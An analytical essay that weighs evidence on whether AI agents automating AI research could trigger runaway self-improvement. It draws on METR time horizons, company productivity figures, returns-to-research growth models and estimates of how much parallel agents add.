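The time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In its original study, from March 2025, METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed people with relevant experience on them. It then fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about an hour, which means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, though the model might finish them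 in minutes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter because it requires more reliable success.

OpenAI analyzed its researchers' requests to AI agents, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of difficulty, but people still had to step in often. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help.

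In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses models' ECI scores to estimate their METR-style horizons at 80% success. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the most advanced models as of 1 September, he calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. By that internal figure, OpenAI's agents would reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

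The 33-fold gap is the better comparison because it doesn't set one company's agents against another company's best model. But it requires Naam to convert a general score into a time horizon, so an error in the conversion would change the gap even if METR's tests and OpenAI's data were both accurate.

Part of the gap arises because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. A researcher, by contrast, may ask an agent to find out why a model has become worse at following instructions, without knowing whether the cause is in the data, the code or the test. Naam thinks the need for automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards neat tasks, and he credits METR with recognizing the problem and working on it.

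Some requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam answers in an addendum. If no one can do a quarter of what researchers ask for, no agent can reach 80% success. There is some reason to suspect that length is not the main cause of failure. Agents succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks and still on 46% of tasks 10 to 20 times as long, if both figures count success in the same way. In METR's original study, by contrast, a roughly fivefold increase in length cut success from 80% to 50%. A slower decline makes the gap much larger at an 80% threshold than at a 50% threshold.

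An agent that needs help can also save time. If a researcher steps in three times, for ten minutes each, while an agent completes a task that would have taken the researcher six hours, the researcher saves five and a half hours. OpenAI can therefore report frequent interventions and still report having an "automated research intern", its name for a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

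But the researcher in this example has to be available, which limits how many agents one person can run. The short horizons are strong evidence that OpenAI could not have removed people from its research in 2026, but weaker evidence about how much its agents speed those people up.

The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen reports that they succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If every project needs both kinds of work, the agents' skill at monitoring training does little to shorten the inference work that people still have to do.

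### Lines of code and self-reported speed

Anthropic has published figures that look far more impressive than a 1.6-fold rise in experiments. The number of lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports eight times as much code per engineer per quarter as in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Claude's share of merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80%.

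The share of code that Claude writes is the least informative of these numbers. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now has Claude write 80 of them, Claude's share is 80% but output is the same. The eightfold increase does measure additional output, but only in lines of code. AI often solves a problem with more code than a person would use, and when code takes little effort to produce, people are more likely to build tools they would once have thought not worth the trouble. METR (2026) considers such counts difficult to translate into productivity in research and development.

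Estimates are lower when surveys ask people directly how much AI helps them. Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold speed-up, while respondents to a METR survey reported 1.4 to 2 times. *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a larger survey, of scientists outside the AI companies. More than 1,800 researchers took part in a ChatGPT pilot in the summer of 2026, and those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI.

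| Measure | Increase | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per researcher at OpenAI | 124-fold | How much AI people use |
| Lines merged per engineer at Anthropic | about 8-fold | How much code they produce |
| Anthropic engineers' own estimate | about 4-fold | How much faster they feel they work |
| METR's survey | 1.4- to 2-fold | How much respondents think AI helps |
| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 1.6-fold | How many ideas they test |

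The measures cover different companies, periods and models, so their results would differ somewhat even if they all measured the same thing. Anthropic's engineers also had early access to some of the strongest models and work for the company that makes them.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, using AI on only some of them. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate AI's effect in late 2026. But the gap between the developers' believed and measured speeds is still a reason to distrust survey answers, including the lower ones.

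Even accurate answers can mislead if people count tasks they wouldn't have done without AI. Someone who uses AI to build a chart tool in two hours instead of eight has worked four times as fast. But if the tool was worth only an hour of their time, the gain to research is small or even negative.

Much of the remaining disagreement disappears once we specify which part of the job gets faster. Suppose a researcher spends half the working week on code, and AI makes that half four times as fast. The week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of a week, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the researcher would be only twice as fast. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. The 50% figure is only illustrative, but the example shows how a fourfold speed-up in coding can coexist with a 1.6-fold rise in experiments.

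Experiments are the measure in the table closest to research output, because an algorithm improves only after somebody has tested an idea. They are still an imperfect measure, since most tests fail and successes differ hugely in value. The 1.6-fold rise in experiments is far below the fourfold speed-up behind the 9% calibration. Anthropic probably has better evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that when METR assessed the company's progress in November, Anthropic redacted the material METR had found most useful.

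### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected this pattern before OpenAI published its data. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development and predicts rapid progress. But he thinks friction will take a growing share of the gains, and that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

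Lambert's first source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a company needs a model that does well on many measures at once, and users don't always prefer the one with the lowest error. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which a company has to gain without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, an earlier effort to automate the design of models, which never changed his job.

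Human attention is the second limit. Lambert argues that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but only some people can get more out of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. OpenAI's data fit this well, since a few people are very heavy users and median use is much lower. Lambert expects AI models to run into the same problem if they take over assigning work, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

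Naam gives less weight to company politics, his third source of friction. People decide which teams get chips and which projects get funding, and they are unlikely to let AI use billions of dollars' worth of computing power unsupervised.

OpenAI shares part of this view. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also doubts that overall progress will grow as fast as its measures of coding and experiments. But agents have also made some of the work easier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

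The best reply to Lambert is that AI's usefulness can jump once models pass a threshold of reliability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any error ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 36% of attempts, so a person has to check everything. At 99% per step it succeeds in 82% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 98%. A small improvement in the model can therefore let a researcher leave it to work without constant checking.

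Something like this happened with coding. Willison called the release of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 an inflection point, because a small improvement took the models across an "invisible capability line" and they could suddenly solve many harder problems. He also suspects that the jump in OpenAI's spending in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers' use of agents depends strongly on what the best model can do, and the average effect of earlier models is a poor guide to the effect of the next one.

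This weakens any forecast that extrapolates the elasticity of 0.10. But Lambert's objection remains, because once agents passed the threshold in coding, something else became the bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers got much better agents and used far more of them, but the number of experiments rose modestly and then nearly leveled off. Another jump in coding would probably help less than the last one, since code is no longer the researchers' main constraint.

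A large improvement in AI models' research judgment could add much more, even with a fixed supply of chips. Suppose one experiment in ten leads to an improvement. A model that could recognize half of the failures in advance would cut the number of experiments per improvement from 10 to 5.5, so the same chips, running the same number of experiments, would yield about 1.8 times as many improvements. As of August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing little work of this kind, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output.

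## Why each further improvement costs more

Economists have measured improvements becoming harder to find in many industries, which supports Naam's claim that progress gets more expensive. But rising costs alone don't rule out runaway self-improvement.

### Why chips kept improving as research got harder

Growth in a technology depends on the number of researchers and how much growth each produces. If the number doubles and growth stays the same, each researcher has become half as productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity this way across a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply.

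Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry has fallen by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it roughly every ten years.

Yet the same figures imply a very high return to research. Over about four decades, research effort rose 18-fold while chip density doubled 20 times, a millionfold improvement. Dividing the growth rate of density (about 35% a year) by that of effort (about 7%) gives a return of about 5. This means that each 1% of extra effort eventually made chips about 5% denser, even though ideas became much harder to find.

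With a return of 5, the loop in Naam's Intel example could have sustained its own acceleration if a 1% gain in density had raised research effort by more than 0.2%. The steady pace of the doublings suggests that the response was weaker, probably because faster processors couldn't do most of the engineers' thinking. AI can do some of that thinking, so Intel's history is a poor guide to how much AI will add to its own research effort.

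### What a steady pace costs

Naam argues that AI companies need exponentially growing resources to keep improving their models at a steady pace. For example, a tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and its developer wants each new generation to score 15 points higher. Without better algorithms or cheaper chips, the next three models would cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion.

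Naam makes the same point about the time a model spends thinking. If every tenfold increase in thinking time adds the same number of points to a test score, a model that starts at one minute per answer needs ten minutes for the first gain, 100 minutes for the second, and almost 17 hours for the third.

Better algorithms reduce these costs. If algorithmic efficiency triples between generations, the next 15 points take only 3.3 times as much computation, and the three models cost about $330 million, $1.1 billion and $3.7 billion. But with a return to research of 1, research effort also has to triple each time. A company that starts with the equivalent of 1,000 researchers needs 3,000, then 9,000, then 27,000. Hiring can't keep up with that for long, which may explain Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the pace.

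But whether these returns count as diminishing depends on the scale. Measured in ECI points, each extra dollar buys less than the one before. On the exponential scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, 15 points is a 3.3-million-fold gain, so a tenfold increase in computation brings increasing returns. Because both scales describe the same models, a curve of ECI scores against computation can't show whether the loop will run away, which depends on how much research the better model can do.

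### How progress can accelerate despite rising costs

The simplest argument for a runaway starts from full automation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a world in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort, E, rises in proportion to efficiency, A. Putting this into the Jones model gives:

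> growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β) = another constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. The table shows how long four successive doublings of efficiency take when λ is 1.

| Who does the research | β | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.8 | 12, 21, 36, 63 |
| AI researchers, whose number grows with A | 0.8 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
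| AI researchers, whose number grows with A | 1.2 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 |

With β at 0.8, ideas get harder to find at the same rate for people and for AI. The human team slows down, while the AI researchers multiply fast enough to speed up. Naam is right that full automation wouldn't eliminate diminishing returns, but a runaway only requires research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

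Epoch's model is more favorable to a runaway than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. In Epoch's model, a 1% gain in efficiency brings 1% more research effort, compared with about 0.59% in the calibration for current AI. Part of this difference would disappear if AI did all the research, so the feedback loop's current strength isn't enough to predict what would happen after full automation.

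### The 2014 argument and Gwern's reply

In a 2014 essay, Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote a detailed reply, *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which quotes the original wording, in which an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor "70% as intelligent as itself". Gwern objected that this makes no sense, because the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. In the updated version on Naam's site, the successor is 40% more intelligent.

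The stronger objection is to the assumption that the AI's resources are fixed. In a follow-up post, Naam used a graph in which the AI's intelligence levels off to argue that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. Gwern points out that the calculation seems to give the AI the same amount of computation for each improvement. One could equally assume that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, in which case nothing stops the AI from acquiring more computers and continuing to improve.

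The Jones model supports Gwern here. Even when the return to research is too low for progress to accelerate, researchers who keep working will keep finding improvements, but more and more slowly. The human team in the table completes its fourth doubling, though that doubling takes 63 months. Naam's 2014 ceiling at twice the first AI's intelligence therefore doesn't follow from diminishing returns alone. His 2026 argument is stronger because it requires only that the self-improvement loop be too weak to speed itself up, not that there be a ceiling.

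Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and Gwern also doubts that its results apply to designing minds. Many of those results concern exact answers in the worst case, but an approximate answer is often good enough. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is famously hard, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Naam cited protein folding as a stubborn problem, and Gwern responds with AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A company building an AI likewise only has to improve on its last design, which may be far easier than finding the best one.

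Small gains can also have large effects. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a good reason not to dismiss an AI that improves slowly, but it doesn't make the self-improvement loop any stronger, and Gwern accepts that returns diminish. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Although he thinks each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, humans still came to control the planet.

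### Estimates from chess engines and other software

Data can show, at least in principle, whether software research has a return above 1. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers measure how much each update raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. To measure efficiency, Epoch converts each gain into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount. It measures research effort by the number of tests that developers run on proposed changes.

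The estimated return is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.54 to 1.12, so the return is probably below 1 but could be above it.

For four other fields, Epoch had only an average rate of progress over several years and the number of people publishing on the subject. The fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) and linear programming (a technique for finding the best plan within given limits). Each estimate combines broad initial assumptions with a single data point, so the results are uncertain.

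| Field | Estimated return to research | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers, linear programming | Medians above 1, none significantly so | Authors of relevant papers |
| Chip density | About 5, from the figures above | Number of researchers |
| US economy | 0.32 (Bloom and colleagues); 0.25 (Epoch's replication) | Research effort across the economy |

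Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight and concludes that software research might have a high enough return for a runaway, but that the evidence isn't strong. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they compare the recent pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which means a return above 1.

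They also expect progress to become much faster at first, whatever the return, because soon after full automation a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress would then slow from that higher speed if the return were below 1, while a return above 1 could bring dramatically better AI within months.

Measuring research effort only by the number of researchers probably overstates the return. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles. The return is then ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. But researchers also have more computing power for experiments. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and makes up two-thirds of the cost of research, total effort grows about 2.8-fold, and the return drops to 1.07.

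The estimate could also err in the other direction. Language models benefit from ideas developed in other fields, such as residual connections, which the Transformer took from computer vision. If the number of researchers in those fields grew more slowly, including them would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimated return.

Another difficulty is that not all the measures of efficiency match Epoch's model. The loop in that model depends on how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips, so the relevant measure is how efficiently a finished system runs. Epoch's computer vision data instead measure how much computation it takes to *train* a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs.

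Researchers at Google DeepMind reviewed Epoch's work in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and considered runaway software improvement plausible and worth preparing for, though unproven. They also cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth within two years of AI reaching a high human level. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still described the evidence as preliminary but urged governments to make preparation a priority. That urgency is reasonable even if the probability is well below 50%, because improved software can be used for further research almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

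### When the stock of chips is fixed

None of these estimates shows whether extra researchers would help much without extra chips. An AI researcher who thinks of a better training method still has to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is zero, labor and chips are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The table shows how total research effort changes if a company gets 100 times as much research labor but no more chips, assuming labor starts out as a third of research costs.

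| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 20-fold |
| 1 | 4.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0 | None |

At an elasticity of 1, a 1% increase in labor raises research effort by only a third of a percent, so a runaway in Epoch's model would require a return to research above 3. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers the company runs. At an elasticity of 0.5, that ceiling is 1.5 times the starting level.

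Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case applies to AI companies, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change the mix. The companies shifted strongly towards chips, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes a software runaway more plausible.

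Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Because the largest models had grown, a realistic test of a new idea needed far more computation than before, so they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which is the left-and-right-shoes case.

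Whitfill and Wu find the second version more convincing, but the data behind it are especially weak. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of research to training computation reported for OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to all four companies in every year. This assumption largely fixes in advance the number of large experiments a company can run. Much of the other data also involved guesswork, and the sample is tiny. The data end before AI did much research, so they can't show whether having smarter researchers, rather than more of them, reduces the number of experiments needed.

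Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, respond to the bottleneck itself by noting that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If training takes a tenth of the computation, a fixed number of chips can run ten times as many experiments, and each may finish sooner. In the most favorable case, experiments multiply as fast as AI researchers do, and the threshold for the return to research falls from 3 back to 1.

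That works only if researchers can learn what they need from models that stay at the same level of ability. If they have to test ideas on the largest models, and the company uses every gain in efficiency to make those models better instead of cheaper, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise. A company could stop improving its largest models for a while and put the savings into research. It would then find out how far results from smaller models carry over, which is the central question in the dispute.

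### Whether better agents are better at improving agents

A more direct approach is to let an AI agent improve itself and see whether the improved version is better at making further improvements. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes such an "ignition test". An outer agent searched for improvements to an inner agent that does AI research. The experimenters then compared the original outer agent with one of the agents it had found. Both had 50 steps to improve the same inner agent, and each made three attempts.

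The test was inconclusive because the results varied so much between attempts. The discovered agent was not obviously worse at the job, but the experimenters couldn't show that it was better. With only three attempts each, they could have detected only a large difference. The test is still a useful model for larger ones, because an agent can get better at research tasks without getting better at improving agents, in which case the loop gains nothing.

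There is also a theoretical reason to expect such loops to stall. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a coding agent that improves itself faces strict diminishing returns if the set of changes it can reach is fixed and the quality of the result has a limit. It escapes only if that set keeps growing by enough. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a low limit. If the programs that carry out calculations on a chip already run at 50% of the possible efficiency, no researcher, human or AI, can more than double their efficiency. AI might make improvements of this kind quickly and then slow down, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

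This may be why the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment stalled. But an agent that can write its own tools may find new kinds of changes even with the same underlying model, and a better model can find still more. People working on NanoGPT kept finding improvements, so a stalled run shows the limits of one agent with one set of tools rather than a lack of improvements left to find.

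## What many agents working in parallel add

A company whose best agent has stopped finding improvements can still run a million copies of it. In his October essay, Naam argues the copies would mostly add speed rather than the ability to solve harder problems. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. That could change if agents got much better at dividing problems among themselves, though he suspects the structure of machine learning problems may limit this.

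### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each agent works alone and has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is:

> 1 − 0.99^N

If each agent independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 10 agents, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. But if the model can't solve the problem at all, each agent's chance is zero, and even a billion agents will fail.

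It's impossible to tell from an average success rate alone whether more attempts would help. A model that solves 1% of the problems in a test may have a 1% chance on each problem, in which case 1,000 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Or it may solve the same 1% every time and never solve the rest, in which case 1,000 attempts would solve no more than one attempt does. Copies of a single model are probably closer to the second case, because they all learned from the same data and have the same blind spots.

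Most tests contain problems of varying difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each of 40 problems on a 100-problem test, a 0.01% chance on each of another 40, and no chance on the last 20.

| Agents per problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 65 |
| 100,000 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 80 |

The gains pick up again after 1,000 agents, once there are enough to solve the harder problems, and end for good at 80. Someone who stopped at 1,000 would probably conclude that the gains had already leveled off, so a flat stretch in the data is weak evidence of a permanent ceiling.

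Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognize the right answer. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof. In AI research, the full check is an experiment, which needs chips. A company with many agents would therefore have to sort their proposals first with a test that uses less computing power. Suppose 1% of proposals are good, and this first test passes all of those but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 good ones and 495 bad ones pass, so 17% of those that pass are good. With a million proposals, 100 times as many pass, but still only 17% of them are good. In *Import AI 475*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers who expect physical resources and testing to hold back AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas.

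Agents that share what they find can solve problems that are practically out of reach for any one of them. Suppose a problem takes five insights, one after another, and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each. An agent working alone has a one in 10 billion chance of finding all five, so even if a billion agents worked separately, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them succeeded. But if 500 agents look for the first insight, share it, and then move on together to the next, they solve the problem about 97% of the time.

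This works only if the agents can recognize each correct step before they have solved the whole problem. Agents trying to make a program faster can time it after every change, but a new way of learning may perform worse than the old one until all its parts are in place. So Naam is right that a lot depends on the structure of the problems. Clark is more hopeful about teamwork and expects that returns could rise as people learn to coordinate agents. His example of a team achieving more than the sum of its parts is the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

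### Steps that have to wait

Agents that build on each other's insights have to wait for them, and adding more agents doesn't remove the wait. Amdahl's law, which limits how much a researcher can gain from faster coding, also applies to teams. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a blog post, traces the law to a paper that Gene Amdahl presented at a computer conference in 1967. If a share s of a task has to happen in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/s. With 5% of the work in sequence, no team can be more than 20 times as fast as one agent. Ten agents are 6.9 times as fast and 100 are 16.8 times as fast, but adding a million more would only raise that to just under 20.

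The limit applies to each task separately. A company with a million agents could work on thousands of tasks at once and finish each up to 20 times as fast, as long as the tasks don't depend on one another. In the self-improvement loop, however, a new model can't help with research until the company has trained it. Suppose each new model takes ten months of research and two months of training. If agents make the research ten times as fast, a generation takes three months instead of 12. If they make it 100 times as fast, a generation takes 2.1 months, and adding more agents can't bring that below the two months needed for training.

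Adding agents alone therefore can't bring the time per generation close to zero, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives as the condition for infinite growth in finite time. But a new generation every two months instead of every 12 would be an enormous change, and better algorithms might shorten training too.

### The parallelization penalty

Teams usually become less efficient well before they reach a hard limit. People duplicate each other's work, wait for each other and spend time keeping each other informed. This loss of output per worker is the parallelization penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes". The exponent λ in the Jones model measures this penalty. If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The lower λ is, the less each extra researcher adds.

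The table shows how many times as fast as a single agent a team makes progress.

| λ | 100 agents | 1 million agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.7 | 25 | 16,000 | 2 million |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 63 | 500 |

When λ is 0.5, a million agents achieve as much as 1,000 that never get in each other's way. When λ is 0.3, they achieve only as much as 63 such agents. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula sets no upper limit on the total gain, so adding agents always helps at least a little.

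But an AI company already has many researchers. If it has the equivalent of 1,000 and uses AI to reach a million, its research labor grows 1,000-fold. Progress then becomes 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and eight times as fast if λ is 0.3. Even with a severe penalty, the company could still get a large one-time speed-up if it has enough chips for the experiments.

Two weeks before Naam's October essay, Clark reported on a short post by Toby Ord that estimates λ for AI agents. Ord compares a "swarm" of agents with a single agent that uses more tokens. A four-agent swarm needed about twice as many tokens in total to match the single agent. Each member used half as many tokens as the single agent, and since the members work at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Four agents that work twice as fast as one imply a λ of 0.5. More generally, Ord finds that using ten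 times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Ord agrees with Naam that the main reason to use a swarm is speed, and that speed uses many more tokens. At a λ of 0.5, finishing a task in a tenth of the time takes 100 agents and ten times as many tokens in total. At 0.3, it would take more than 2,000 agents and over 200 times as many tokens. But Ord's conclusion about the self-improvement loop is less reassuring than Naam's. He had hoped λ would be lower for AI agents, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

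### What explosion models assume about λ

In Epoch AI's model, only the return to research, λ/β, determines whether an explosion occurs, so one can occur at any positive λ if β is low enough. Economists usually estimate only this ratio because many pairs of λ and β would fit the same historical data.

λ still affects how an explosion would unfold. Every example in this table has a return of 1.25 and starts with a doubling of algorithmic efficiency that takes 12 months. As in Epoch's model, AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows with efficiency.

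| λ | β | Months per doubling | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | 32-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 12, 11.5, 11.0, 10.6 | 8-fold |

Progress accelerates in every row, but at a λ of 0.3 the acceleration would be hard to notice for years. A λ of 1 is the simplest choice for a model and the most favorable to a sudden explosion, because a company could then multiply its researchers without losing any efficiency. If Ord's estimate holds for AI research, that choice is too optimistic, but the loop wouldn't necessarily die out.

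### How far the charts can be trusted

Naam uses two charts to compare the measured gains with those assumed in studies of an intelligence explosion. One chart covers up to 100 parallel agents and the other up to a billion. In the billion-agent chart, he scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. All the curves therefore agree at ten agents and differ only beyond that point.

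The table applies this unit to some simple curves, chosen for illustration.

| Shape of the curve | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | 1.5 | 2 |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | 2 | 9 |
| Power law, λ = 0.3 | 3 | 500 |
| Power law, λ = 0.5 | 4.2 | 14,600 |
| Power law, λ = 1 | 11 | 111 million |

At 100 agents, the gain with a λ of 0.5 is about twice that of a curve that adds the same amount for every tenfold increase in agents. At a billion, it is about 1,600 times as large. Almost all of that difference comes from extending the curves through seven more tenfold increases, and a small error in the early measurements could make the wrong curve appear to fit. Naam's 100-agent chart is the stronger evidence because it needs far less extrapolation.

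The gap also depends on what the curves measure. Suppose a single agent gains ten points on a test whenever it uses ten times as many tokens. With λ at 0.5, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds five points, so a billion agents would score 45 points more than one. If the gain from going from one agent to ten counts as one unit, the billion agents reach nine units in test points but 14,600 in research effort. A chart comparing test scores from experiments with research effort from a growth model would therefore show an enormous gap even if the agents performed exactly as the model assumed.

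Naam measures intelligence by the ability to solve harder problems, while the growth models measure how much research gets done. This may explain why Ord finds a λ high enough to worry him while Naam sees the gains from parallel agents disappear. If AI progress comes mostly from many modest improvements, as Anthropic holds, research effort is the better measure and the gap is probably much smaller. An experiment could settle more of this by having teams of different sizes improve the same training algorithm and measuring how fast each makes it more efficient.

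### Faster research brings smarter models sooner

The distinction between speed and intelligence is clear as long as the model stays the same. It starts to become less clear in the self-improvement loop, because AI research produces smarter models. Suppose a new generation takes a year of research, and parallel agents cut this to six months. None of the agents has become smarter, but after a year the company is two generations ahead instead of one. Each copy of the new model may now have a 1% chance of solving a problem that no copy of the old model could solve, and 1,000 copies would then almost certainly solve it.

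Speed alone doesn't make progress accelerate, though. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that three successive generations of models take 12, 17 and 24 months. A team that works twice as fast cuts these to 6, 8.5 and 12 months. Each model arrives sooner, but each generation still takes longer than the last.

To keep up a steady pace, the company has to keep adding agents, and λ determines how many. If β is 0.5, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency requires twice as many agents when λ is 0.5, and 3.2 times as many when λ is 0.3. The doubling also lets the same chips run about twice as many agents. Leaving aside the chips it needs for experiments, the company could therefore just keep pace if λ is 0.5, but would fall behind if λ is 0.3. So the link between speed and intelligence is a strong reason to expect smarter models sooner, but a weaker reason to expect a loop that sustains its own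 acceleration.

Naam's remaining defense is that the loop may need conceptual breakthroughs to become self-sustaining. If no copy of the current model can make the next breakthrough, faster research only means the company gets stuck sooner. People could still supply the breakthroughs while agents did the incremental work, but by Amdahl's law, the wait for those breakthroughs would limit how fast the whole field could move. If that wait took up a fifth of the time that progress now takes, even an unlimited number of agents could speed up progress at most fivefold.

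### Crowding among human researchers

Estimates of the return to research already include a parallelization penalty, because they come from the history of human research, and human researchers get in each other's way too. Suppose the data give a return of 1.25, enough for a runaway in Epoch's model. Multiplying this by a λ of 0.5 would count the penalty twice, lowering the return to 0.63 and wrongly implying that self-improvement would slow down.

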